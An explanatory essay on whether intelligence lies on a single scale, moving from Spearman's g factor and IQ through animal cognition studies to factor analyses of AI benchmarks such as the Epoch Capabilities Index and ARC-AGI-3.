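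Inaccurate tests make correlations look weaker than they are, and Charles Spearman devised a correction for this. He tested it by having a man and a woman each fire several rounds at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands. With this correction, Spearman put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. The correction goes wrong if the estimates of error are wrong, and one of his own calculations gave a correlation of 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1.

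A simpler method, principal component analysis, is enough to show where a general factor comes from. Suppose that many people take ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. We put all the tests on a scale that gives each a variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 1, so that the total variance is 10. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. Since the tests are all alike here, they get equal weights, and the component's share is

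(1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 37%.

The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and the 9 × 0.3 comes from its correlations with the other nine. The remaining 63% is split equally among nine other components, at 7% each. So a general factor stands out clearly even when no two tests are strongly correlated. But part of that 37% is automatic, because ten uncorrelated tests would still give a first component with 10% of the variance, and five would give one with 20%.

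g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in actual intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. By the same formula, g would account for that much of the variance in a set of ten tests if their average correlation were between 0.33 and 0.56.

Suppose we pick two people at random from the example with correlations of 0.3, and that scores follow a bell curve. Whoever does better on one test has about a 60% chance of doing better on any other. One person would beat the other on all ten tests in only about 7% of pairs, or 18% if the correlations were 0.5. So most pairs of people are like S and P in the earlier example, each ahead at something. As with physical fitness, how we weight the tests matters much less when we rank people whose scores are far apart.

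### Why do the scores go together?

The most common explanation is a shared cause. Spearman later thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and other psychologists have proposed mental speed or working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. If they are right, strengthening that cause would improve performance at everything.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without any such cause. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent basic processes, and each test draws on 30 of them at random. Any two tests will share about nine processes, and their scores will correlate at about 9/30, or 0.3. Ten of these tests would produce the same general factor with 37% of the variance, even though no process was more important than the others. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that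 researchers largely ignore this sampling theory but can't easily dismiss it, because nobody seems able to design a test that measures only one ability.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. On this theory, abilities that start out independent become correlated as the child grows up. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these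 changes better than a model with a single general factor. This is direct evidence about growth, which the other theories mostly lack, but it covers only two abilities over a short period late in development.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway have revised Thomson's idea. In their process overlap theory, tests sample some processes more than others. Almost every test draws on a few general-purpose processes, such as controlling attention, and each kind of test also draws on processes of its own. That would explain why all the tests correlate with one another, and why verbal tests correlate more strongly with other verbal tests than with spatial ones. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* prefers this theory partly because it is simpler and partly because it is better for equity. Equity may be a good reason to design tests in a certain way, but it isn't evidence about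 why the scores correlate.

In the last three theories, g summarises people's abilities but does not cause them, much as a stock-market index summarises share prices. The theories have different implications for minds unlike ours. If one cause drives all abilities, a being with much more of it should surpass us in all of them, provided that its mind works in the same way. If the correlations between abilities come from shared parts or from the way children grow up, we have no reason to expect them in something that has different parts or was never a child.

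### Gardner's intelligences, and very able people

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, rejected the idea of one general intelligence in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He described seven separate intelligences (linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, and two for understanding other people and oneself) and later added an eighth for recognising plants, animals and other natural things. He pointed out that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the others, and that a child may be a prodigy in music or chess but ordinary at other things.

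These facts prove that the abilities are partly separate, which is compatible with g. In 2006, Beth Visser and two colleagues tested the stronger claim that they are independent by giving 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Scores on the language, logic, spatial and nature tests rose and fell together much as in any other set of mental tests, while scores for bodily skill and music were less closely related to g. Gardner objected that all tests of this kind require some language and logic. He may be right, but then his theory needs better tests, and without them it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Spearman calculated that about half of the variation in musical talent was due to general intelligence and half was specific to music, which suggests a compromise between the two views.

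There is better evidence that abilities are less closely correlated among very able people. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between mental tests were about twice as high in people with low IQs as in people with high ones. Spearman had seen a hint of this in students at Columbia University, who showed lower correlations between subjects than his schoolboys did. He thought this was because students specialise in the courses that suit their purposes.

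Part of the effect may be an artefact of tests with too few hard questions, which can't separate excellent test-takers from very good ones and so show weaker correlations at the top. Researchers also disagree about how large the effect is after they correct for such problems. If the effect is real, g is least informative at the upper end of the human range, where any extrapolation to superintelligence has to start.

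### An IQ of 1,000

The positive manifold is a pattern in how people differ, so we can learn little from it about what they all have in common. Almost everyone has two lungs, so the number of lungs explains almost none of the difference between fast and slow runners, although nobody could run without them. Similarly, nearly everyone can learn a language and recognise a face, so these abilities matter less to g than their importance would suggest. If everyone's score on every test doubled, the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would g.

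It also follows that a single person or machine doesn't have a g factor. As *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains, g is a feature of a population. A person's estimated ability also depends on the group that researchers used to calculate it, so we can't properly compare it with an estimate from another population, even if both populations took the same tests.

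IQ is a position in a ranking. The makers of a test give it to a large sample of people, put their results in order, and assign numbers so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of people of the same age. The scale has no true zero, since an IQ of 0 would mean a rank so low that nobody would be expected to hold it, not an absence of intelligence. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as one with 70, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. Physicists can use the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, but psychologists have no equivalent scale for intelligence.

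This is why "an IQ of 1,000" has no defined meaning. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the average and would be expected in about one person in 10^784, while the observable universe is thought to contain about 10^80 atoms. A machine that answered every question on an IQ test correctly would get the maximum score, but we couldn't tell from that score how well it would do on harder questions.

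People who talk about a machine with an IQ of 1,000 presumably mean that it would be far more intelligent than anyone alive. Such a machine may well exist one day, but they will have to describe its intelligence by what it can do, because an IQ of 1,000 doesn't stand for any amount of intelligence.

### The ladder of nature

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists compared goldfish, rats, cats and monkeys as if they were rungs on the ladder that Kelly mocks. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this practice in 1969 and blamed the ladder for the lack of any real theory in comparative psychology. These animals are all living species with their own long histories, and none is descended from another, so lining them up can't show how intelligence evolved. Hodos and Campbell wanted researchers to compare species along actual lines of descent.

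Most comparative psychologists came to accept this argument. But it is about history and doesn't by itself rule out a ranking by ability, just as one cousin can be taller than another even though neither is the other's ancestor.

In the 1980s, after reviewing decades of experiments, the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed as a null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ from one another in intelligence, in kind or in degree. He made an exception for humans because of language. A fish may fail a test that a monkey passes because it saw the apparatus poorly, wasn't hungry enough, or couldn't make the right movement, and Macphail thought that no experiment had yet ruled out explanations like these.

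Macphail's hypothesis is very hard to refute, since there is always another possible explanation when an animal fails a test. That is also a weakness, because a hypothesis can survive when the experiments are poor. Few biologists now believe that a frog and a chimpanzee are equally intelligent. If Macphail were right, there would be a single scale with two steps, with people on the upper step and every other vertebrate on the lower one.

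### General factors in animals

If the members of a species differ in general ability, an animal that does well on one test should tend to do well on others. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, pooled 555 correlations between tests and found a mean of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). This is weak compared with the human figures. Ten tests that all correlated at 0.185 would have a first principal component that explains 27% of the variance.

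A general factor can explain a sizeable share of the variation in test scores even when the tests are only weakly correlated. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, mentions general factors that explain 30–60% of the variation in various species, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives 38–43% for mice. The mice took only five tests. With that many, an average correlation of 0.25 is enough for the first component to explain 40% of the variance, and it would explain 20% even if the tests were uncorrelated. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, looked back at three earlier searches for a general factor. Each had fifteen correlations, and the number below 0.25 was six in one, eight in another and twelve in the third. Studies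 like these typically use fewer than twenty animals.

However, poor tests could make a strong general factor look weak. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, found that repeatability, which measures how consistently individual animals differ when retested, averages only about 0.15 to 0.28. If two tests each had a repeatability of 0.25, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise an observed correlation of 0.185 to 0.74. If the repeatability were 0.15, the corrected figure would be 1.23, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. These figures come from different collections of tests, so neither result is a valid estimate, but they show that a strong factor measured badly could produce much the same raw average as a weak one measured well.

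Even scores on tests of what is supposedly one ability may not correlate. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern of correlation among various tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response. Where animals do have a general factor, it may be narrower than ours. Many animal tests depend on the same skill, learning to associate a colour or a place with food, so a good associative learner would do well on all of them without being clever in other ways.

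Differences between species seem to fit one scale better. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many experiments on primates and found that some groups, with the great apes at the top, did better across different kinds of task. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) instead counted reports in the scientific literature of primates inventing new behaviour, using tools, learning from others, deceiving one another, and extracting hidden food. Across 62 species, a single component accounted for about 65% of the variance in these measures. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks that require self-control, and found that species with larger brains did better. In one task, an animal had to reach round the side of a transparent tube to get food instead of reaching straight for it.

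A rough ranking of primates therefore seems possible, but it is less clear how much it shows about intelligence in general. MacLean's tasks both tested self-control, so they can't show whether other abilities rise with it. Counts of behaviour in the wild also depend heavily on a few groups. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys together account for 96% of recorded tool use in primates. These groups stay far ahead even after allowing for how often scientists have studied them. If a few species are high on everything, the correlations between measures can be strong even when the remaining species are in no particular order. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, adds that correlations across species need not come from a shared mental mechanism. For example, larger primates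 tend to live longer, which gives them more time to learn many different things.

### Chimpanzees, orangutans and toddlers

Deaner's combined experiments included no people and no tests of social ability. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared people and apes on both physical and social tasks. They tested 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. Everyone did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward when its container moved, or choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just seen, follow someone's gaze, or understand what a person was trying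 and failing to do.

On the social tasks, the children got 74% right, while chimpanzees and orangutans got between 33% and 36%. On the physical tasks, the children only matched the chimpanzees, at about 68%, and orangutans got about 59%. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead of both species on both kinds of task.

| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
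|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

(The percentages mean little by themselves, since in some tasks a guess would be right a third or half of the time.)

The equal scores on the physical tasks also hide differences. Chimpanzees were better at following containers that changed places, adding one quantity to another, and using a stick to reach a reward. Children were better at following a hidden object and at judging causes before they acted. So neither group was better at everything, although the children scored higher on average when the social tasks are included.

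There are two reasons for caution. First, the tester was human, so only the children were reading the gestures of their own species. Apes may also do better in other social tests. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where someone would wrongly expect to find an object, as if they understood that the person had a false belief. Second, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their development ahead of them. A general advantage in learning could be too small to see at that age and become huge by twenty.

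Other researchers have since given similar sets of tests to other animals. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* tested baboons and macaques, whose results were broadly like those of the apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Ravens have far smaller brains than chimpanzees, so this counts against ranking animals by brain size. It could also mean that the tests are too coarse to tell clever animals apart.

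### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The most famous case of an animal beating people at a mental task comes from Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes chimpanzees that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average, and 210 milliseconds is too short to look around the screen.

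A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% right at the shortest time, 210 milliseconds, almost as many as he got right at the longer times. Nine university students got worse as the time shortened, and got only about 40% right at 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before his final test, and the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and both matched Ayumu. This shows that some people can match him with practice, but not how many. The original conclusion was also about young chimpanzees in general, but Ayumu was the only young one in the comparison. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

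Chimpanzees may still respond faster. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, took about 700 milliseconds to respond to numerals between 1 and 19, whereas people took between 1,000 and 1,500. The people were again untrained, so a fairer comparison needs a task that nobody has practised, such as searching boxes for food while remembering which are already empty. The best chimpanzees could remember at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee could remember more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. In Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compared their performance to that of seven-year-old children.

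### Why people have had so much more effect on the world

A toddler's physical skills are about equal to a chimpanzee's, and a chimpanzee's working memory may be close to a child's, yet of the two species, only humans have built cities. People who treat this gap as a warning about superintelligent AI usually attribute it to individual brainpower, which is a natural explanation because our brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes.

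Herrmann and colleagues argue for a different explanation, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Young children are unusually good at learning from other people, and they use this ability to acquire language, tools, and later writing and mathematics. Most of the abilities that distinguish adults from apes are therefore learned from other people. A child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of them.

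Each human generation also adds to the culture it inherits. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Their food included nardoo, a fern that is nourishing when prepared the Yandruwandha way but can otherwise be harmful. There is no reason to think Burke and Wills were less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't learned how to prepare nardoo properly.

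To pass on a recipe like that, people must copy steps whose purpose they don't understand. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that children who watch someone use a tool copy the actions as well as the result, while great apes seem to pay attention mainly to the result. An ape that finds its own way to the same result may be showing more intelligence than a child who copies, but it will leave out any useful step whose purpose it didn't understand.

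The timing also supports the cultural explanation. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but people have transformed most of the Earth's land only in the last 10,000 years or so, with brains no larger than before. Larger populations, farming, trade and writing can explain this change more easily than greater individual ability can, because they let people keep and combine what others had discovered.

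Culture can't be the whole explanation, because other animals don't benefit from ours nearly as much. The chimpanzees in the sanctuaries had grown up in close contact with people, and Ayumu's family had taken part in experiments for years, but none of them has learned to do what an ordinary ten-year-old does at school. In *Why did humans surpass all other primates*, the neurologist Nitrini (2024) attributes more of the difference to the brain. He argues that the growth of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, improved abstraction, reasoning and working memory, and that these made language possible. He presents this as an opinion, and he agrees that language and culture in turn changed the brain.

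Hansen and Fuentes (2026), in *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science*, report that scholars widely agree that many other primates also have some form of culture, though most think human culture is distinctive. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, has attributed the difference to our ability to understand and share intentions. De Saint-Laurent (2015), in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey*, objects that he underrates the social skills of other apes.

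Individual ability and culture probably strengthened each other. Where there is more to learn from others, evolution should favour better learners, who may then be better at solving problems alone too. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this on two species of orangutan kept in similar conditions in zoos. As the theory predicts, Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones, although two species can differ for many other reasons. The Sumatrans also explored more cautiously and less roughly, which may have helped them as much as any difference in intelligence.

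## Do AI systems fall on one scale, and are humans on it?

Developers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions or software bugs to fix. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Both are higher than the typical correlations between people's scores on mental tests.

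Early studies disagreed about how many factors explained this pattern. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac then found a single general factor in the results of 591 models on twelve tests. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict models' performance on other tasks. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, since factors mean little unless the tests cover most aspects of intelligence. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different, just as we test children and adults differently.

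Newer studies mostly find one dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses 19 models on five benchmarks and finds that the first principal component explains 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and its first factor explains 75%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across 96 model configurations (each is one model at one level of effort) and twelve benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40–60%.

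The number of smaller factors is less certain. Researchers often run the same analysis on tables of random numbers of the same size, and keep only the factors that are larger than nearly all the random ones. Using this test, Zhu kept one factor, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) kept up to three. Kearns kept five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Maimon, Cohen and colleagues used different rules in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) and found eight. So there is one strong factor, and several weak ones that appear with some methods but not others.

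### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left after the general factor. In its wider collection of benchmarks, the first component captured only about half of the variance, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of steps, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the writer immediately recognised this pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5.

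Epoch AI calls the two explanations for the large first component "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the contingent one, the abilities have little to do with each other, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent explanation. The early language models fit the deep one, because they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks just by learning to predict text.

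Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, AI can still improve at everything, but developers have to invest in each improvement separately.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

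The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to give every model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. A simple average would have flattered models that took only easy tests. They proceeded as follows:

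1. Give each model m an unknown capability, C, and each benchmark b an unknown difficulty, D, and an unknown slope, α (alpha).
2. Assume that the model's score is σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
3. Start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and compare the predicted scores with the real ones.
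4. Adjust all the numbers together until the squared errors add up to as little as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
5. Fix the zero and the unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would change no prediction, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%. We can also compare two models that never took the same test if other models' results link their tests.

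The published index now draws on 41 benchmarks and rescales these numbers so that GPT-5 scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the scores in September 2026 as 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late October, Astra shared the top place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1's score had risen two points in a few weeks even though it was not a new model, presumably because Epoch AI had refitted the index to new results.

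Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time people need for them. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%.

But this method would rank every model whatever the scores looked like, because it assumes that each model has only one capability. Ho and colleagues say that this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity. The method's prediction errors show how far off the assumption is. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. Lee's separate indices for mathematics and software, from a year later, show a similar split. Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167.

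Zhu tested how much information is lost by using a single score, hiding each of twelve benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid or practical work, such as GDPval, which consists of professional tasks, an average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that the weaker factors aren't just noise.

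### Why do models improve at everything together?

Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones raises the correlations between scores on different tasks. Similarly, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

To see how much this matters, Zhu subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date would predict. The general factor then explained 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%, but the margin of error was so wide that the real fall could be zero or more than twice as large. When Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the pattern therefore remained in both studies.

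Zhu points out that newer models really are better, so the part that goes with release date isn't merely an error, but it does affect what we can infer. Most large models have similar designs and learn from much the same web pages and books. They differ mainly in how much data and computing power their developers used, and more of either raises almost every score. That could produce a strong general factor among models even if tasks such as mathematics and translation relied on quite different internal mechanisms. Maimon and colleagues accordingly describe the analogy between factor analysis of models and of people as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

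### Profiles instead of totals

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence that measures ten abilities separately before adding up the scores. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed and two kinds of long-term memory. Each is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories, because a model of this kind doesn't keep learning after training.

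The total is a composite score, and its equal weights are as open to dispute as any others. But each ability can contribute at most 10%, so exceptional mathematical ability can't make up for a lack of memory. A machine could score 100% only by reaching the adult standard in all ten abilities, and it would then score 100% whatever the weights.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues replaced the total score with 18 separate scales. They rated about 16,000 questions on how much each one demands of abilities and knowledge such as attention, spatial reasoning or the natural sciences. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The levels describe the questions, so, unlike in the ECI, a model's result doesn't depend on which other models took the test. A total would also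 hide their finding that larger models mainly gain knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gain more in logic, learning and understanding other minds.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at one task proves little about a system's intelligence, since a developer can produce that skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a student who reaches a good standard of Spanish in six months shows more intelligence than one who takes six years, other things being equal. The more the new tasks differ from the old ones, he argued, the more credit the system should get.

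Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few patterns of coloured squares before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new pattern. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player has to discover the goal and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

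People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra twice on the same day, and the score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can remember of earlier moves. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the higher score and adds that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

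The standard harness is fairer for comparing one model with another. But if we want to know what a machine can do, it seems wrong to ignore the better harness, just as we wouldn't think less of a chess analyst for keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one, such as rereading a long record because it can't form lasting memories. They think this makes AI look more general than it is. Whether it matters in practice depends on how often the workaround fails.

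Astra may now need about as many moves as people do to learn an unfamiliar game. But it almost certainly needs far more words to learn a language, since children hear something like a hundred million by their early teens and large models train on trillions. Evolution arguably gave children a head start, though. To rank people and models by Chollet's measure, we would therefore again have to choose weights, this time for moves, words and inherited knowledge.

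AI also seemed to have difficulty learning over longer periods as recently as July 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and reported that they struggle to learn from the experience. Astra appeared two months later, so this result may already be out of date.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

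Even the leading models are hard to rank. The results below are from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (November 2026). The two names in the Claude column refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
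| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | not given |

Claude dominates Astra on these four benchmarks. Gemini is behind both at programming and science but ahead of both at business workflows, so ranking it against either requires deciding how much weight to give each benchmark. The table is limited evidence, because companies choose which benchmarks to publicise at a launch.

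The differences between AI and people are larger and stranger. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), asks how a system that outdoes people at advanced mathematics can fail at a primary-school problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to ordinary word problems, several models did much worse. Most of Mitchell's examples involve models that have since been replaced, but she argues that such failures persist.

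She also writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This can be true even though benchmark scores are highly correlated. If one model is better than another at mathematics, we can predict fairly well that it will be better at programming too. But we can't assume, as we would with a person, that a model which solves Olympiad problems can also count kiwis.

Recent reports give some idea of where the weak spots are now:

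- **Understanding what someone wants.** The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that the November version of Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user asked for. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he adds that most of the feedback he saw was negative.
- **Ordinary office work.** Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. According to Mantell and Stewart, the models could not yet replace its staff. At operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on a benchmark called OSWorld 2.0, taking about forty minutes per task.
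- **Physical skill.** The best model in the table scores 64.9% at controlling a simulated robot with two arms. Most people can use their own two arms without thinking about it.

Some gaps are closing quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, even with the standard harness. Mantell and Stewart report similar progress at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. In the spring even the top models had trouble winning it, but by October they won more than nine runs in ten at the basic difficulty. The version of Claude released in September scored 27.6% on the robot benchmark, and the one released in November scored 64.9%.

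The profile as a whole may not be getting smoother, because the strong abilities are improving too. Nobody seems to have tracked a fixed, representative set of tasks for long enough to find out. Benchmarks are a biased sample. Epoch AI suspects that the ones on which top models do badly attract the most attention, and developers stop using those that every model passes, so the remaining tests will always make AI look weak somewhere. Company announcements are biased in the other direction. There is little data, but these results fit a pattern in which gaps close fastest where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise many times.

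Weak spots may also matter less than they seem. The commenter on *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* who expects AI always to have some weak spots also expects it to learn to work around them, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But he doubts that such workarounds will be enough for a system attempting something really big.

### Why people may not be on the models' line

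Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on science questions and 5, 15 and 25 on visual puzzles. Their scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. A person who scores 35 on the science questions and 90 on the puzzles is behind every model on the first test and ahead of every model on the second, so she can't be placed on the single scale that fits the models.

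This is close to what happened in 2024. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, correctly answered about half of the questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Skilled people from other fields had correctly answered about a third with full internet access. GPT-4o solved fewer than one in ten of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while ordinary people solved well over half.

No choice of numbers in the ECI's formula can reproduce these results. Each benchmark's curve rises with capability, so the formula predicts that the more capable of any two test-takers will do better on every benchmark. That is roughly true of a 2023 model and a 2026 model, but it was badly wrong for GPT-4o and an ordinary person.

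The best models of 2026 solve about 98% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and no longer trail people on that test. If AI matched or beat people on every test that people care about, we could rank it above them without a single scale. Until then, we can place people on the same scale as AI by leaving out the benchmarks that people find easy, but that means choosing weights that favour the machines.

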